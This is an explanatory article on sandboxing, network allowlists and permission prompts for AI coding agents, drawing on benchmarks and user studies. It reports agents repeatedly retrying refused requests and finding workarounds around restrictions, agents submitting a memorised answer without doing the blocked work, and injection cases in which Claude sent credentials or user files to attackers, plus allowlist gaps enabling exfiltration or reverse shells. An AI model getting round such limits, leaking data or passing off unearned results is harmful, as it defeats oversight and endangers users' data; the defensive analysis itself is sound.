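On the 82 possible tasks, the share of runs in which the agent gave up barely rose, from 2.4% to 2.7%. Timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% of runs and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. Some of the runs that timed out might have succeeded with a longer limit.

The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks 100 times each under the open and strict policies. Under the strict policy, the typical cost of a run roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed at about 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Nearly all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building tools from source or finding substitute data.

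Among the 2,051 strict runs with complete records, 675 included at least one refused operation. Runs that hit the network restriction had 10.5 requests refused on average, and one had 171. An estimated 62% of refused network requests went to a destination that the proxy had already refused in the same run. Many of these retries were probably automatic, since package installers retry by default.

This persistence makes refusals a noisy warning sign. Agents doing harmless work had 5,250 network requests refused in 500 runs, so a refused attempt to send out a key would be easy to overlook. A proxy that explained its refusals might prevent some retries, but the one in this test returned an error with no explanation.

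An agent that is refused access can also submit an answer it didn't work out. The task that the network rules made impossible was to count the tokens in a dataset on Hugging Face, yet in 13 strict runs agents submitted the exact number the grader expected. In the run that *Permission Denied* describes, the proxy refused the download and the agent counted nothing, so it may have memorised the number in training. A result that looks complete is therefore weak evidence that a restricted agent obtained the data it needed.

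### Approval instead of fixed limits

An operator can instead have a person approve or reject each action. This doesn't rule out any task in advance, because the person can allow any package or website, but it requires their attention. NVIDIA warns that developers who must repeatedly approve actions can become habituated and start approving risky ones without reviewing them.

Requiring approval for an agent's actions can produce hundreds of prompts per session. *Aegis OS* applied different approval rules to 28,087 tool calls from 52 real coding sessions. Asking about every change would have interrupted 53.3% of the calls, or about 288 per session. Exempting commands that begin with approved words would have reduced this to about 154. The paper's proposed system asks only when the agent's finished changes leave its isolated workspace, which would have produced about 6 prompts per session.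 These figures come from the system's own developer.

Anthropic's paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 288 prompts per session, a user would reach the 50th less than a fifth of the way through. However, reducing the number of prompts would not be enough to make approval reliable, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

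In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect that the true share is higher.

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Still, the gap suggests that users engage more when they occasionally review a plan for the whole task than when they review a stream of individual commands.

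Reading a prompt carefully doesn't help if it omits the important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear, for example because it named a setup script but didn't show what the script contained.

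Approval also fails when an attacker deceives the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security exercise in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials. The instruction came from the user, so a check based on the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the network and on readable files would have stopped the attack.

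### Approving once or every time

A lasting approval prevents repeated interruptions but can cover actions the user never considered. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. They identified 291 calls that went beyond what the user had earlier approved, such as working in a different project folder. An "Always Allow" setting would have stopped none of them, because it allows every later call to an approved tool. Most of these calls were probably not attacks, but an attacker could use the same permission.

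Approving every call separately avoids this problem only if the user reads each request. In the same study, 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and 3 said they read prompts carefully.

Li and colleagues propose lasting approvals with a limited scope. A user might allow searches within one folder, and the system would ask again if the agent searched elsewhere. Their system detected 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary. The rate is high partly because they labelled the calls using the system's own definition of a boundary. One call in five crossed a boundary, so the user would still face regular prompts.

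Users may not want to set such limits in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) compared rules written by 113 participants with approval of each action and with review by a model. It found that the participants' rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", then approved most of the harmful actions when prompted.

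NVIDIA recommends asking for approval every time, but only for infrequent exceptions. Its scheme lets the agent work freely in its own folder, covers other known needs with a short list, and prevents users from overriding company-wide bans on critical files. These restrictions keep the number of prompts low. In Anthropic's internal use, Claude Code's sandbox, which denies network access by default, reduced permission prompts by 84%. The same reduction would cut the 288 prompts above to 46.

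### One task with three network settings

A task from the benchmark shows what each network setting allows. The agent must fit a statistical model in the R programming language with a package that R users normally download from CRAN, a public archive. Suppose the data is private, a dependency contains hostile code, and the harness contacts the model from outside the sandbox.

| | Open network | Allowlist of 205 domains | No network |
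|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading the package | Works from CRAN | CRAN is blocked, but a permitted Ubuntu server has the package | Fails unless the operator installed it beforehand |
| Reading online documentation | Works | Works on listed sites | Fails unless a local copy exists |
| Fitting the model | Works | Works | Works if the package is present |
| Reverse shell to an unlisted machine | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
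| Upload to an unlisted site | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Leak through a listed site | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Secret hidden in the finished work | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The first two columns correspond to settings that *Permission Denied* tested. Under the strict policy, the proxy blocked requests to CRAN's main servers in 31 of 36 runs, and agents searched until they found the package elsewhere. They calculated the correct averages in all but two runs. Every run still failed, because the grader's new R session couldn't find the package where the agents had been able to install it. Under the open policy, 88.9% of runs succeeded.

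The benchmark didn't include a setting with no network. Its official solutions use the network in 36 of the 89 tasks, which gives a rough idea of how many would need preparation to run offline. Some of those downloads are unnecessary, and the researchers' replacement solutions for several tasks use no network.

The allowlist provides less protection than its refusals suggest. It permits every address under amazonaws.com, where anyone can rent storage or a server, so an attacker could obtain a permitted address and use it to receive uploads or even a reverse shell. Removing that entry would improve security but break two of the researchers' replacement solutions, which download essential files from amazonaws.com. The researchers say they measured how much the policy reduces performance and did not measure how well it protects.

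Data can leak even through a destination the agent needs. Anthropic had to let Cowork reach Anthropic's own service. A planted file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that service. The allowlist worked as configured, because the service was an approved destination. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

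Both leaks fail if the sandbox has no network access, but the model's provider still receives whatever the agent reads, as Anthropic notes in its documentation.

### Where the cost is small

The restrictions block little useful work when the agent's needs are known in advance, as when it fixes a bug in a project whose packages are already installed. The best evidence is that the official solutions to 50 benchmark tasks still worked under the strict policy. An operator can look for other suitable projects by running each one's existing build and tests under the planned restrictions before giving it to an agent.

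Some of the loss of useful work on other tasks may be avoidable. Removing administrator rights caused most of the loss, so an operator could let the agent keep them inside a disposable microVM and enforce the network rules outside it. The agent could then install software normally without gaining control of the host, unless it escaped the microVM. The benchmark didn't test this arrangement, and administrator rights give hostile code more ways to attempt an escape.

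The dispute over restrictions is real for work whose needs become clear only along the way, such as researching an unfamiliar problem, trying out new packages or debugging against a live service. Nobody can write a short, complete allowlist for such work in advance. A broad list leaves more routes for data to escape, while a narrow one forces the agent to use laborious workarounds or the user to approve more requests. Asking a person to approve each new destination is reasonable at three a day, but the evidence on habituation suggests that it would offer little protection at a hundred.
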